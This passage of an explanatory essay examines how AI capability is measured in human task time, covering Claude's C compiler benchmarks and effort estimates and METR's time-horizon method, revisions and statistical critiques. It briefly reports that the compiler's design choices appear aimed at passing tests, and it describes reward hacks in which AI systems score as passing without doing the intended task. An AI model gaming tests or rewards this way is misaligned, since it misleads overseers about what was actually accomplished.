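| Insert 100,000 rows | 0.065 s | 0.113 s | 1.7 |
| Group and sort rows | 1.218 s | 8.39 s | 6.9 |
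| Update selected rows | 0.016 s | 1.31 s | 82 |
| Combine two tables and group | 0.002 s | 52.5 s | 26,235 |
| Find rows absent from a second table | 0.047 s | 7,432 s | 158,129 |
| All 42 operations | 10.3 s | 2 h 6 min | 737 |

One query accounts for about 98% of the total running time. Without it, Claude's version would take roughly 10 to 15 times as long as GCC's, so the headline ratio of 737 is a poor measure of typical performance.

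The post's explanation for that query also doesn't work. It attributes a slowdown of about 4 times to poor use of registers and another 2 or 3 times to larger code, which multiply to about 12. It also assumes that SQLite compares every row of one table with every row of the other, about a billion comparisons, but no single processor core could make that many in the 0.047 seconds GCC's version took. More likely, GCC's version used a quicker method and Claude's version reached the same answer by a different path through SQLite. That would suggest a translation error that checking the query results can't detect.

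Claude's compiler does have a problem with registers, though. On a small test program with 32 variables, it produced code that ran 4.2 times slower than GCC's unoptimised output and 41.6 times slower than GCC's optimised output. It produced exactly the same file at both optimisation settings tested. Backus had worried that FORTRAN would fail if its programs ran at half the speed of handwritten code. By a similar standard, Claude's compiler would probably fail at the part of the work that took most of IBM's effort, though it compiles a far larger language, and for several processors.

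### How much human work was it?

People have compared Claude's compiler with very different amounts of human labour. The most informed reviewer is Lattner (2026), who worked on the LLVM compiler system and started its C compiler, Clang. In *The Claude C Compiler*, he called Claude's compiler a competent textbook implementation, of the sort "a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project".

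| Comparison | Human effort | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| COCOMO applied to 100,000 lines | 25 to 75 person-years | People write every line at the rates of 1970s projects, and the job needs that many lines |
| The history of GCC | Thousands of contributors since 1987 | The product includes GCC's optimiser, its dozens of processor types and decades of fixes |
| A small C compiler such as TCC | No figure | Fast, simple translation is enough, and the output can be slow |
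| A strong undergraduate team | No figure | The design is standard and the product is at an early stage |

GCC's history is the least useful of these because it reflects the effort spent on a product that does far more. The COCOMO range is at least for a program of the right size, though duplicated code may inflate it. Agents often rewrite functions that already exist, and Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates.

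Fabrice Bellard's TCC shows that a C compiler can be small if its author gives up most optimisation. Claude's compiler has a more elaborate design, with 15 optimisation passes, but this adds little speed to the compiled code. The estimate of equivalent human time is therefore larger if it counts those passes as work a human would also have to do, and smaller if it is based on the speed of the compiled code.

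Lattner was describing the quality and maturity of the design, and he didn't say how long the students would take. In *LLVM ist a mess* (2024), a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, willy and paulj mention a University of Waterloo course in which four students build a compiler in three months. At 15 hours a week each, that is about 780 hours, or five person-months. But a course compiler doesn't have to build Linux, which depends on many GCC extensions that aren't in the C standard. Strong students may also be experienced programmers. *Comparing the Same Project in Rust, Haskell, C++, Python, Scala and OCaml* (2019) describes several student compiler teams whose members had at least two years of full-time work experience from internships. Nearly all of them had programmed for 7 to 13 years.

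An experienced developer's record is a better starting point. A contributor to the 1990 newsgroup thread *time to write a compiler* wrote the front end of a C compiler for Data General computers, using an existing code generator and optimiser. He had a reasonable compiler after about nine months, but needed another couple of years to make it rock solid. An expert would also have to write simple back ends for a few processors and support the GCC extensions that Linux requires, so matching what Claude's compiler does would probably take a few person-years. That is well below the COCOMO range and well above a course project, but it is a rough guess because nobody has timed an expert on this specification.

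The guess depends heavily on the specification. In the discussion from 2000, people might describe both jobs as "making a C compiler for a new machine", but the estimates are under a week for adapting lcc and 15 person-years for a competitive back end, a factor of nearly 800. To estimate the person-time for "a C compiler" meaningfully, an estimator has to specify which programs it must compile, for which processors, how fast the compiled code must run and what the builder may reuse.

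### What the model already knew

Carlini calls the project a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access and used only Rust's standard library. This describes the tools fairly but leaves out what the model had learned in training. Lattner found data structures and names that LLVM developers would recognise at once, and concluded that the source code of both GCC and LLVM was in the training data. He thinks Claude "effectively translated large swaths of them into Rust". He also mentions observers who found standard headers and utility code that closely resembled existing versions.

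Lattner doesn't consider this cheating, and points out that he learned from GCC when he built Clang. How it affects a comparison of effort depends on whether training data works more like a textbook or a software library. A programmer with a textbook doesn't have to invent a method but still has to write and debug the code, while one with a library gets code that other people have written and usually tested.

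The compiler's history supports both readings. According to Lattner, the first major commit set out the basic architecture in one go, which would be remarkable for a developer who had only read about compilers. But the compiled code is slower than GCC's with optimisation off, which it should not be if the agents could have reproduced GCC's register allocator from memory as a working component. The model seems to have been much better at reproducing the design of a good compiler than the details that make its output fast. Memorisation tests can show how much code a model can reproduce verbatim, but they can't easily measure how much a partly memorised design helps.

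The agents used the test suites and GCC to find out what correct output was and, in the kernel experiment, which files to search for a bug. People had put years of work into these tools, and a human team would save time by using them too. A fair human comparison would therefore give an engineer who already knows GCC and LLVM the same tests and the same copy of GCC, but no libraries beyond Rust's own. Someone who has only taken a compiler course would take longer, and someone allowed to use LLVM's back end could skip much of the job.

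Tests can also mislead a worker who relies on them. Lattner thought that several design choices were meant to pass the tests rather than solve the general problem, and he doubted that the compiler would handle code beyond its test suite well. The student teams in the 2019 comparison had to guard against this because their instructors ran a set of secret tests once, after the final deadline. Claude's compiler had a similar check when outsiders first tried it. On fresh installations of two common Linux systems, it couldn't compile the "hello world" program from its own instructions because it didn't look in the right folder for two standard files.

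## METR's timed tasks and the time horizon

METR has timed experts on well over a hundred jobs. It gave the same jobs to AI systems and used the human times as a scale of difficulty. An AI's time horizon is its position on that scale. The jobs are smaller than building a compiler to the specification that Claude's compiler met, which nobody has timed an expert doing.

### The tasks and the people

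Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three collections. Ninety-seven come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, with a nominal length of eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, called SWAA (software atomic actions), to measure early language models, since GPT-3 scored zero on HCAST. Each SWAA task is a single step that takes 1 to 30 seconds.

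| Example task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script that converts data, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster using a graphics processor | 8 hours |

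A program scores every result on METR's tasks, and the instructions contain nearly everything a worker needs to know, but ordinary work is less tidy. METR rated its longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or unclear scoring, and found an average of 3.2 per task and never more than 8. Writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each extra kind lowered AI success by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted, so four hours of METR's tasks are probably easier for an AI than four hours of a typical job.

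METR calls the people it times baseliners and each timed attempt a baseline. The paper uses just over 800 baselines totalling 2,529 hours. The 249 attempts at SWAA tasks lasted seconds each, so nearly all the hours come from the 558 attempts at longer tasks, which averaged about four and a half hours. Of those 558 attempts, 286 succeeded. METR had no usable human time for 21 HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated a time for each.

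The baseliners for the longer tasks were contractors with professional skills in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. *Think Fast* (2026), a paper that reuses the HCAST times, counts 140 baseliners for the full collection of 189 tasks. The baseliners worked in the same computing environment as the AIs while METR recorded their screens and audio, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a web app that could time them more precisely.

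The baseliners knew their field but had never seen the task. METR designed the tasks to need little background, but its researchers watched 50 recordings and found that baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things like how to forward a network port. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

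On HCAST, METR banned AI tools and discarded attempts that used them, so HCAST times are unassisted, as defined earlier. RE-Bench baseliners could use AI tools, so RE-Bench times are not unassisted. AI help could not shorten those times, because METR fixed them at eight hours, but it could raise the pass mark, which is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. The paper gives no rule for SWAA, though a three-second question leaves little time to consult an assistant.

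### From human times to a horizon

METR sets a task's length to the geometric mean of its successful baseline times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. Successful runs of 1, 2 and 4 hours give a length of 2 hours, while their arithmetic mean is 2 hours 20 minutes. The geometric mean limits the influence of the few people who take far longer than everyone else. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicts AI success better than the arithmetic mean does.

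Each AI then attempts each task about eight times. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the AI's 50% horizon, and the slope *β* sets how sharply *p* falls each time the task's length doubles. For each AI, the fit uses the *h* and *β* that make the AI's actual successes and failures most likely. Each task in a family of *n* similar tasks has weight 1/√*n*, so that a large family, such as one of crossword puzzles, doesn't dominate the result.

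Suppose an AI has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the predicted success rate is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.6 \times 2}} \approx 23\%$$

Solving the formula for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate:

$$t_p = h \times 2^{-\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)/\beta}$$

For 80% success, the logarithm is ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing that by 0.6 puts the 80% time horizon 2.31 doublings below 4 hours, at about 48 minutes.

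The next table compares this AI with another that has the same 50% horizon and twice the slope.

| Task length | Success, slope 0.6 | Success, slope 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 92% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% | 23% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 8% |
| *80% horizon* | *48 minutes* | *1 hour 48 minutes* |

A company that wants to hand over one-hour jobs would much prefer the second AI, even though both have the same 50% horizon.

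A 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, so a model's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The choice of curve can make an AI's 50% horizon fall when its record improves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) altered the record of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

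*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems. It calls the logistic curve a convenient form that doesn't describe how an AI's reasoning breaks down. A different curve ranked the AIs in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar magnitude, so the order of AIs on METR's chart is probably more dependable than the exact number of hours beside each one.

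### Whose four hours?

Changing how METR combines the human times would change every horizon. In a January 2026 post for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the 2025 paper's main authors, estimates that using the arithmetic mean would raise the average times by about 25%.

Baseliners' unfamiliarity with a task makes it look longer, but leaving out failed attempts makes it look shorter. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 4 hours, and a third gives up after 6. METR's method takes the geometric mean of the two successful times, which is about 2 hours 50 minutes. If the third person would have finished after 8 hours, the geometric mean of all three would be 4 hours. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a study early, could count the third attempt as evidence that the task takes more than 6 hours. David Rein, a co-author of the 2025 paper, says in a podcast interview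 (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*) that METR would need more attempts per task to use it effectively.

How long a task takes also depends on the skill of the person doing it. METR's baseliners were probably faster than the average software engineer, but Kwa thinks top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still.

Familiarity with the code made the largest measured difference. The researchers took five recent issues from one of METR's own repositories, split one in two, and timed both the code's maintainers and outside contractors. They have times from both groups for four of the six jobs.

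| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a step that failed with a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1.0 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical routine | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| One half of the divided issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1.0 |
| Add simple comments to ten Python files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 0.75 |

The range of 5 to 18 times quoted earlier comes from these measurements. A maintainer graded each solution, with 1.0 meaning the change was ready to use and 0.25 meaning it needed corrections first. The lowest ratio therefore comes from an unfinished job, which the contractor would have needed longer to complete. The contractor on the divided issue also worked on a slightly different version.

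The AIs' success rates were roughly in line with the contractors' times. Adding the comments took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half. Three AI models failed at it in about 30 attempts between them, which is less surprising given the contractor's time. But the contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools or techniques in the codebase, while the AIs knew these but had trouble with the wider context of a real project. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours.

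All four jobs were short for a maintainer, and some evidence suggests that the gap narrows on longer work. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, includes estimates of how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR had its baseliners try six of the issues. On the four estimated at under 15 minutes, their geometric mean time was 33 minutes, whereas METR's analysis assumes a typical time of 3.9 minutes for that group. On the two estimated at 1 to 4 hours, they averaged 132 minutes, close to the 120 that the analysis assumes. Six issues are very few, but the pattern fits the earlier point that learning the code takes up a larger share of the time on small repairs.

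### The baseliners' own success rate

Kwa and colleagues also fitted the success curve to the human baseliners, this time counting their failures, and found a 50% horizon of about 90 minutes. In the same paper, OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of around 110 minutes, so on a literal reading it was already ahead of professionals in 2025.

METR considers the human figure artificially low. It paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task, so it would have expected their horizon to be about eight hours. But the payment scheme rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up early if they could earn more on another task. Some participants also lacked the right expertise. Many failures are therefore weak evidence that a competent person could not have done the task.

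The opposing argument is that these are the only human success rates available for the tasks, and that METR's 50% and 80% thresholds are unrelated to how often people succeed. One proposed alternative is to find the task length at which an AI's success curve crosses the baseliners' curve. The AI is more reliable than the people METR hired on tasks shorter than that, and less reliable on longer ones.

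That crossing point depends heavily on the human data. Suppose the AI has a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, and the human curve has a slope of 0.4. If the human horizon is 1.5 hours, the AI is more reliable on tasks of up to 28 hours. If the human horizon is 8 hours, the AI is more reliable only on tasks shorter than one hour. The AI's slope matters just as much. With the 1.5-hour human horizon, lowering the AI's slope to 0.45 moves the crossing point beyond 10,000 hours, or more than five person-years, even though the AI's 50% horizon is still 4 hours. METR would need more baseliners, and better-paid ones, before this comparison could support firm conclusions.

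The objection does expose a weakness in the usual reading of METR's figures. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half the baseliners succeeded. A task labelled "eight hours" took about that long for the people who finished it, but a typical professional might not finish it in a day.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein for AXRP, raised a similar problem. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation might each take someone who knows how a couple of minutes, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein answered that METR wanted to leave rare expertise out of the measure as far as possible. AI models could already solve olympiad mathematics problems that are too hard for nearly everyone, but often failed at ordinary jobs only slightly harder than booking a flight. He suggested that time might be closer to the number of actions a task requires, but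 said this was still an open question.

### Fixed times and changing tools

These choices matter less for the trend, because METR compares every AI with the same human times. If every task length is overstated by a factor of two, so is every horizon, and the doubling time stays the same. Similarly, an economic index with a fixed base values each year's output at the prices of one chosen year, so a change in the total reflects a change in what people produced. On METR's 2025 tasks, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for o3, doubling every 207 days on average (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days).

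The protection fails if the error depends on task length. SWE-bench Verified's time estimates look far too low for a newcomer on short issues and about right on long ones. Weaker AIs succeed mostly on short issues, so their horizons come out too short. GPT-4's November 2023 version had a horizon of 8.6 minutes on METR's tasks but 1.2 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, while OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes on METR's tasks and 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. This bias is probably one reason the horizon appeared to double about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024.

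The units of a fixed scale also stay the same while everyday work changes. METR collected the original times by early 2025, and its HCAST baseliners worked without AI tools. A four-hour HCAST task then took a contractor who was new to the task about half a day. If a contractor with a 2026 coding agent can do it in one hour, it still counts as four hours on METR's scale. A manager who reads "four-hour horizon" as half a day of that contractor's current work would overestimate the AI by a factor of four.

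If METR timed people again with new tools and every time fell by half, every AI's horizon would also fall by half, though none of the AIs had changed. In practice the times wouldn't fall evenly. A contractor could pass the easier tasks to an agent and check the answers in minutes, while tasks beyond the agent would take nearly as long as before. Repeating the measurements every year would therefore mix improvement in the AIs with improvement in the tools people use. The old times are better for tracking AI progress, as long as anyone quoting a horizon also gives the base year.

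### The January 2026 revision

METR eventually had to change the tasks because newer AIs were passing most of them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the original tasks took between one and four hours, the range that contained the time horizons of the best 2025 models. So an AI developer could, perhaps unintentionally, raise its score considerably by training on a few similar problems.

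METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15. METR changed another 53 tasks, with new time estimates for 26 of them. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of these with measured human times fell from 6 to 5. METR therefore relies mostly on estimates of how long people would take for these long tasks.

METR re-scored 14 of its 33 models on the new suite. The table shows the 50% horizons of five of them, in minutes.

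| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimated time horizons of older models mostly fell and those of newer models rose, which made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Since 2019 as a whole it stayed at 196 days, but METR hadn't re-scored the models from before 2023, so it joined their old results to the new series, as statisticians often do when they update the basket of goods in a price index. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two suites don't measure exactly the same thing.

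The additional long tasks narrowed the margins of error. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to about 21 hours on the old suite, and runs from just under 3 hours to about 12 on the new one. But individual tasks still affect the estimates a lot. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on the handful of RE-Bench tasks among them.

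These intervals don't account for errors in the human times. METR compared repeated baselines of the same task, and checked its estimates against measured times where it had both. It concluded that 80% of single baselines are within about a factor of 3 of the true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of 4. With errors this large, the longest listed tasks probably include many whose lengths were overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest AIs. In METR's rough simulations, correcting for this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

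Kwa relays a related warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham. If METR consistently overestimates or underestimates the long tasks, it could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025, because only the most recent AIs depend on those tasks. None of the tasks takes more than about 30 hours, and METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. (METR's November 2026 suite, the subject of the next section, concerns longer work.)

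### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AIs. For 29% of the tasks, the human time is an expert's estimate rather than a measured time.

The two Berkeley statisticians replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, called a *spline*, that can bend but never fall as tasks get longer. In the simpler of their two models,

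$$\ln\left(\frac{p_j}{1 - p_j}\right) = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

where *α<sub>j</sub>* is the ability of AI number *j*, and *f* converts human time into difficulty for an AI. All 26 AIs share the same *f* and the same slope. If *f* is a straight line, the model becomes a version of METR's in which every AI has the same slope.

The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that the 30-minute tasks in METR's suite are, on average, barely harder for an AI than the 2-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

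A flexible curve will always fit its own data at least as well as a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian also tested it on tasks that weren't used to fit it. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the models to four and predicted the results in the fifth, then repeated this for each group. They scored the predictions in 12 ways. The straight-line version did better than METR's usual model on 11 of the 12, and both of Nguyen and Fithian's models did better than the straight line on all 12, although for most individual AIs the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

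Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For some of these, the new horizon lies outside METR's original 95% confidence interval. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves nearly coincide. The re-analysis therefore changes the estimates for 2023 and 2024 much more than those for 2026. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

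They don't explain the flat stretch, but METR's recordings suggest one possible cause. If baseliners spent up to three quarters of a short task reading instructions and working out how to submit, a task rated at 10 minutes may contain only 3 minutes of actual work. Differences in human time between such tasks would then partly reflect the length of the instructions, which probably affects an AI much less.

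In one METR experiment, changes that made a task slower for people made it easier for o1. The task was to find a fact in a set of documents. Researchers gave the files meaningless names and removed the report's name from the question. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact name in the question, which didn't quite match the file name, and guessed when it found nothing. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely.

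Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the AIs' abilities without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, these scores almost matched METR's published horizons, and did so more closely than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own model. They conclude that METR's method may in effect measure a general ability and label it in units of time. If so, the rise on the chart would still be real progress, but the hours and minutes on its axis couldn't be taken as literally.

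The relationship between task length and difficulty could change again for longer tasks. Going from 30 hours to 300 may not increase difficulty by the same amount as going from 3 hours to 30, and a model that assumes a straight line can't detect the difference.

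## METR's November 2026 tasks and work longer than a week

An evaluation can measure an AI's ability precisely only if it includes tasks that the AI fails, and by early 2026 METR's suite was running out of them. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, METR's Ajeya Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that are estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR put the model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours to 66 hours, which is more than a week and a half of full-time work. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein as calling the measurement "extremely noisy". The estimates also became more sensitive to the analysts' choices. When METR corrected a mistake in its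 curve-fitting in early 2026, estimated horizons fell by up to 20% for recent models and changed less for older ones.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next round of evaluations on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. By that account, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

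Reports of the update give a doubling time of about 3.6 months across the old and new suites. At that rate, horizons would be about ten times as long after a year. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart, which would make them eight times as long.

### Times that nobody has measured

Timing people becomes impractical for tasks this long. In METR's 2025 paper, about half the attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, so timing three successful completions of a 1,000-hour task would take about six attempts. The three successes alone would require 3,000 hours of skilled work, more than the 2,529 hours spent on all the baselines in that paper. Each person would work full-time for 25 weeks. If AI time horizons double every four months, they would nearly triple before the first result came in.

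The human times for very long tasks therefore have to come mostly from estimates. Most of METR's estimates for the older suite were within a factor of 4. If the estimates for very long tasks are as accurate, a task listed at 1,000 hours could easily take 250 to 4,000 hours, or six weeks to two years of full-time work.

Having more tasks helps if the errors in the estimates are independent. If a single estimate is typically off by a factor of 4, or two doublings, averaging 16 independent estimates cuts the typical error to half a doubling, a factor of about 1.4. Averaging would not remove an error that all the estimates share, as in Wheeler's total for Linux, and shared errors seem likely here. Estimators may all picture the same unusually capable engineer, or all forget the weeks that someone loses to a wrong approach.

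METR's standard analysis treats each task's human time as exactly known. Nine days after METR's update, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in those times affect METR's results. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* lets the times vary and carries the uncertainty through to the horizons and the doubling time.

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
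| Include uncertainty in the human times | Confidence intervals for horizons widen by 14% |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| Add a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
| Any of the variations tested | Doubling time moves by less than 10% |

The systematic error matters most. With an error of that size, the true horizon behind a published figure of 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

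Stronger baseliners may have done METR's harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler says could change the doubling time but that he cannot test without more data from METR. Suppose the people who did the one-hour tasks would need 60 hours for a task that METR lists at 30 hours because a better engineer recorded the time. An AI whose horizon grows from 1 hour to 30 on METR's scale has doubled it 4.9 times. Measured against the people who did the one-hour tasks, its horizon has grown from 1 hour to 60 in the same period, which is 5.9 doublings. A published doubling time of 4 months would then be 3.3 months. Estimated times would have the same bias if estimators imagine a more senior person for a six-month project than for a one-day repair.

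### Tasks that people have to score

Longer tasks also make it harder to decide whether the AI succeeded. METR describes running each task in its older suite six times, or about 1,000 runs per AI. A program scores the runs, and METR's staff mainly check those that may contain *reward hacks*, in which the AI gets a passing score without doing what the task intended. If an expert needed an hour to judge each run, scoring one AI would take half a person-year.

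Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks of this kind. According to Newsroom America, in one task models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers graded the results and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The evaluation-design results have still improved. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful. Perhaps an evaluation can meet a minimum standard without being one METR would want to run, but such coarse grades are very open to interpretation. They can't be used to estimate a doubling time, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

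One explanation for the weakness is how companies train the models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries many solutions, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer at once. It's harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where months may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good. In separate follow-up work, METR also found that AI performance drops substantially when scoring covers the quality of the whole result rather than only what an algorithm can check.

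Person-time is also a poor measure of difficulty for these tasks. It works best when most competent people would finish given enough time. An experienced researcher might design a useful evaluation in an afternoon, while someone with poor judgment might work on one for months without success. Daniel Filan's differential equation example illustrates the same problem on a smaller scale.

### What a 1,000-hour project is

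Even a perfectly accurate human time would be somewhat ambiguous. In a January post on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) asks whether a three-year horizon means that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project if a manager gives it the same amount of feedback, or that it can do the whole project without any. METR's tasks at the time involved no back-and-forth with a person, so it concludes that "there is no right answer". The tasks were also self-contained, whereas most human jobs that last months require collaboration.

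In longer tasks, it is also less clear how well the worker knows the code. METR's baseliners are newcomers throughout a short task, but someone who spends 1,000 hours on a project is a newcomer for perhaps the first 50. A 1,000-hour label therefore mostly measures the labour of an experienced maintainer rather than a newcomer.

The number of people matters most. Two invented projects would each take one engineer 1,000 hours. In the first, a logistics company needs software to read files from 40 suppliers, each with its own format. The engineer spends 40 hours designing a common format and then 24 hours on each of the 40 converters. The second is to find out why a database occasionally loses records. It takes 25 rounds of diagnosis and repair at 40 hours a round, and each round starts from what the last one revealed. One person has to do 30 hours of each round, and others can share the remaining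 10, which are testing.

If a share *q* of the work can be divided evenly among *n* people, the calendar time in working hours is

$$T_{\text{team}} = T_{\text{solo}}\left[(1 - q) + \frac{q}{n}\right]$$

This has the same form as the earlier formula for a tool that speeds up part of a job, with extra people in place of the tool. It leaves out the time people spend coordinating.

| | File converters | Database fault |
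|---|---|---|
| Solo time | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Share of the work that people can divide | 96% | 25% |
| Team time with 10 people | 136 hours | 775 hours |
| Team time with 40 people | 64 hours | 756 hours |

Ten people finish the converters in under three and a half weeks, but they need more than 19 weeks to fix the database. Both projects take 1,000 hours of effort, but that figure is much less useful as a measure of difficulty for an AI. An AI that can do 40-hour tasks could in principle complete the converters by doing the design first and then doing each converter as a separate job. To fix the database, it has to carry what it learns through all 25 rounds.

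METR's rules partly avoid the problem by excluding jobs that people could easily split into independent pieces. METR would probably count the converters as one 40-hour task followed by 40 tasks of 24 hours each. Its typical long task is more like the database, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Most real projects fall between these two.

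### Long projects as bundles of tasks

Cotra argues that software work gets easier to divide as it gets longer. In a one-hour task, such as debugging a failing test, the right next step depends on everything the programmer has just done, so it makes no sense to give each line to a different person. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, has recognisable parts, but they constantly affect one another. For example, the game's rules depend on how the graphics work. One person making many small decisions would probably still finish fastest.

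In a month-long project, such as building an online shop, a design document can set out how the pieces fit together, and several people can work on separate parts. Projects of several person-years nearly always have milestones and a team. Cotra concludes that very few tasks are intrinsically a year long the way fixing a bug can be intrinsically an hour long. Her possible exception is a mathematician who struggles with one hard conjecture for a year before making a breakthrough.

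If the extreme version of this is true, an AI that can consistently do 80-hour tasks can make progress on a project of any size. Some copies would divide up the work as managers, and others would do the parts and keep records good enough that no copy needed to remember the whole project. Because AI labour is cheap and patient, the agents could also write far more documentation than a human team would tolerate.

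Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. People on a project benefit from an intuitive understanding of the whole that isn't written down in task lists, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough to do without that understanding might itself be a two-month task. At 167 hours a month, the project in her example would take about 1,000 hours and the planning 334. By this rough estimate, bundling could reduce the horizon an agent needs to start the project to a third of the project's length. An agent limited to 80-hour tasks would still fall well short of that.

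Cotra also reports her colleague Tom Cunningham's suggestion that the calendar time a large team would need may be a better measure of a task's difficulty than the time one person would need. The older METR tasks couldn't show which measure was better, because they ran up to perhaps 20 hours, and Cotra says solo time and team time are very similar over that range.

If Cunningham is right, horizons measured in solo time should start growing faster than exponentially, even if AI progress stays steady. The invented figures below assume that an AI's horizon in team time doubles every four months and that longer projects have room for more people. Solo time is team time multiplied by the number of people.

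| Month | Horizon in team time | People who can usefully share the work | Horizon in solo time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 hours | 1 | 20 hours |
| 4 | 40 hours | 1 | 40 hours |
| 8 | 80 hours | 2 | 160 hours |
| 12 | 160 hours | 5 | 800 hours |
| 16 | 320 hours | 16 | 5,120 hours |

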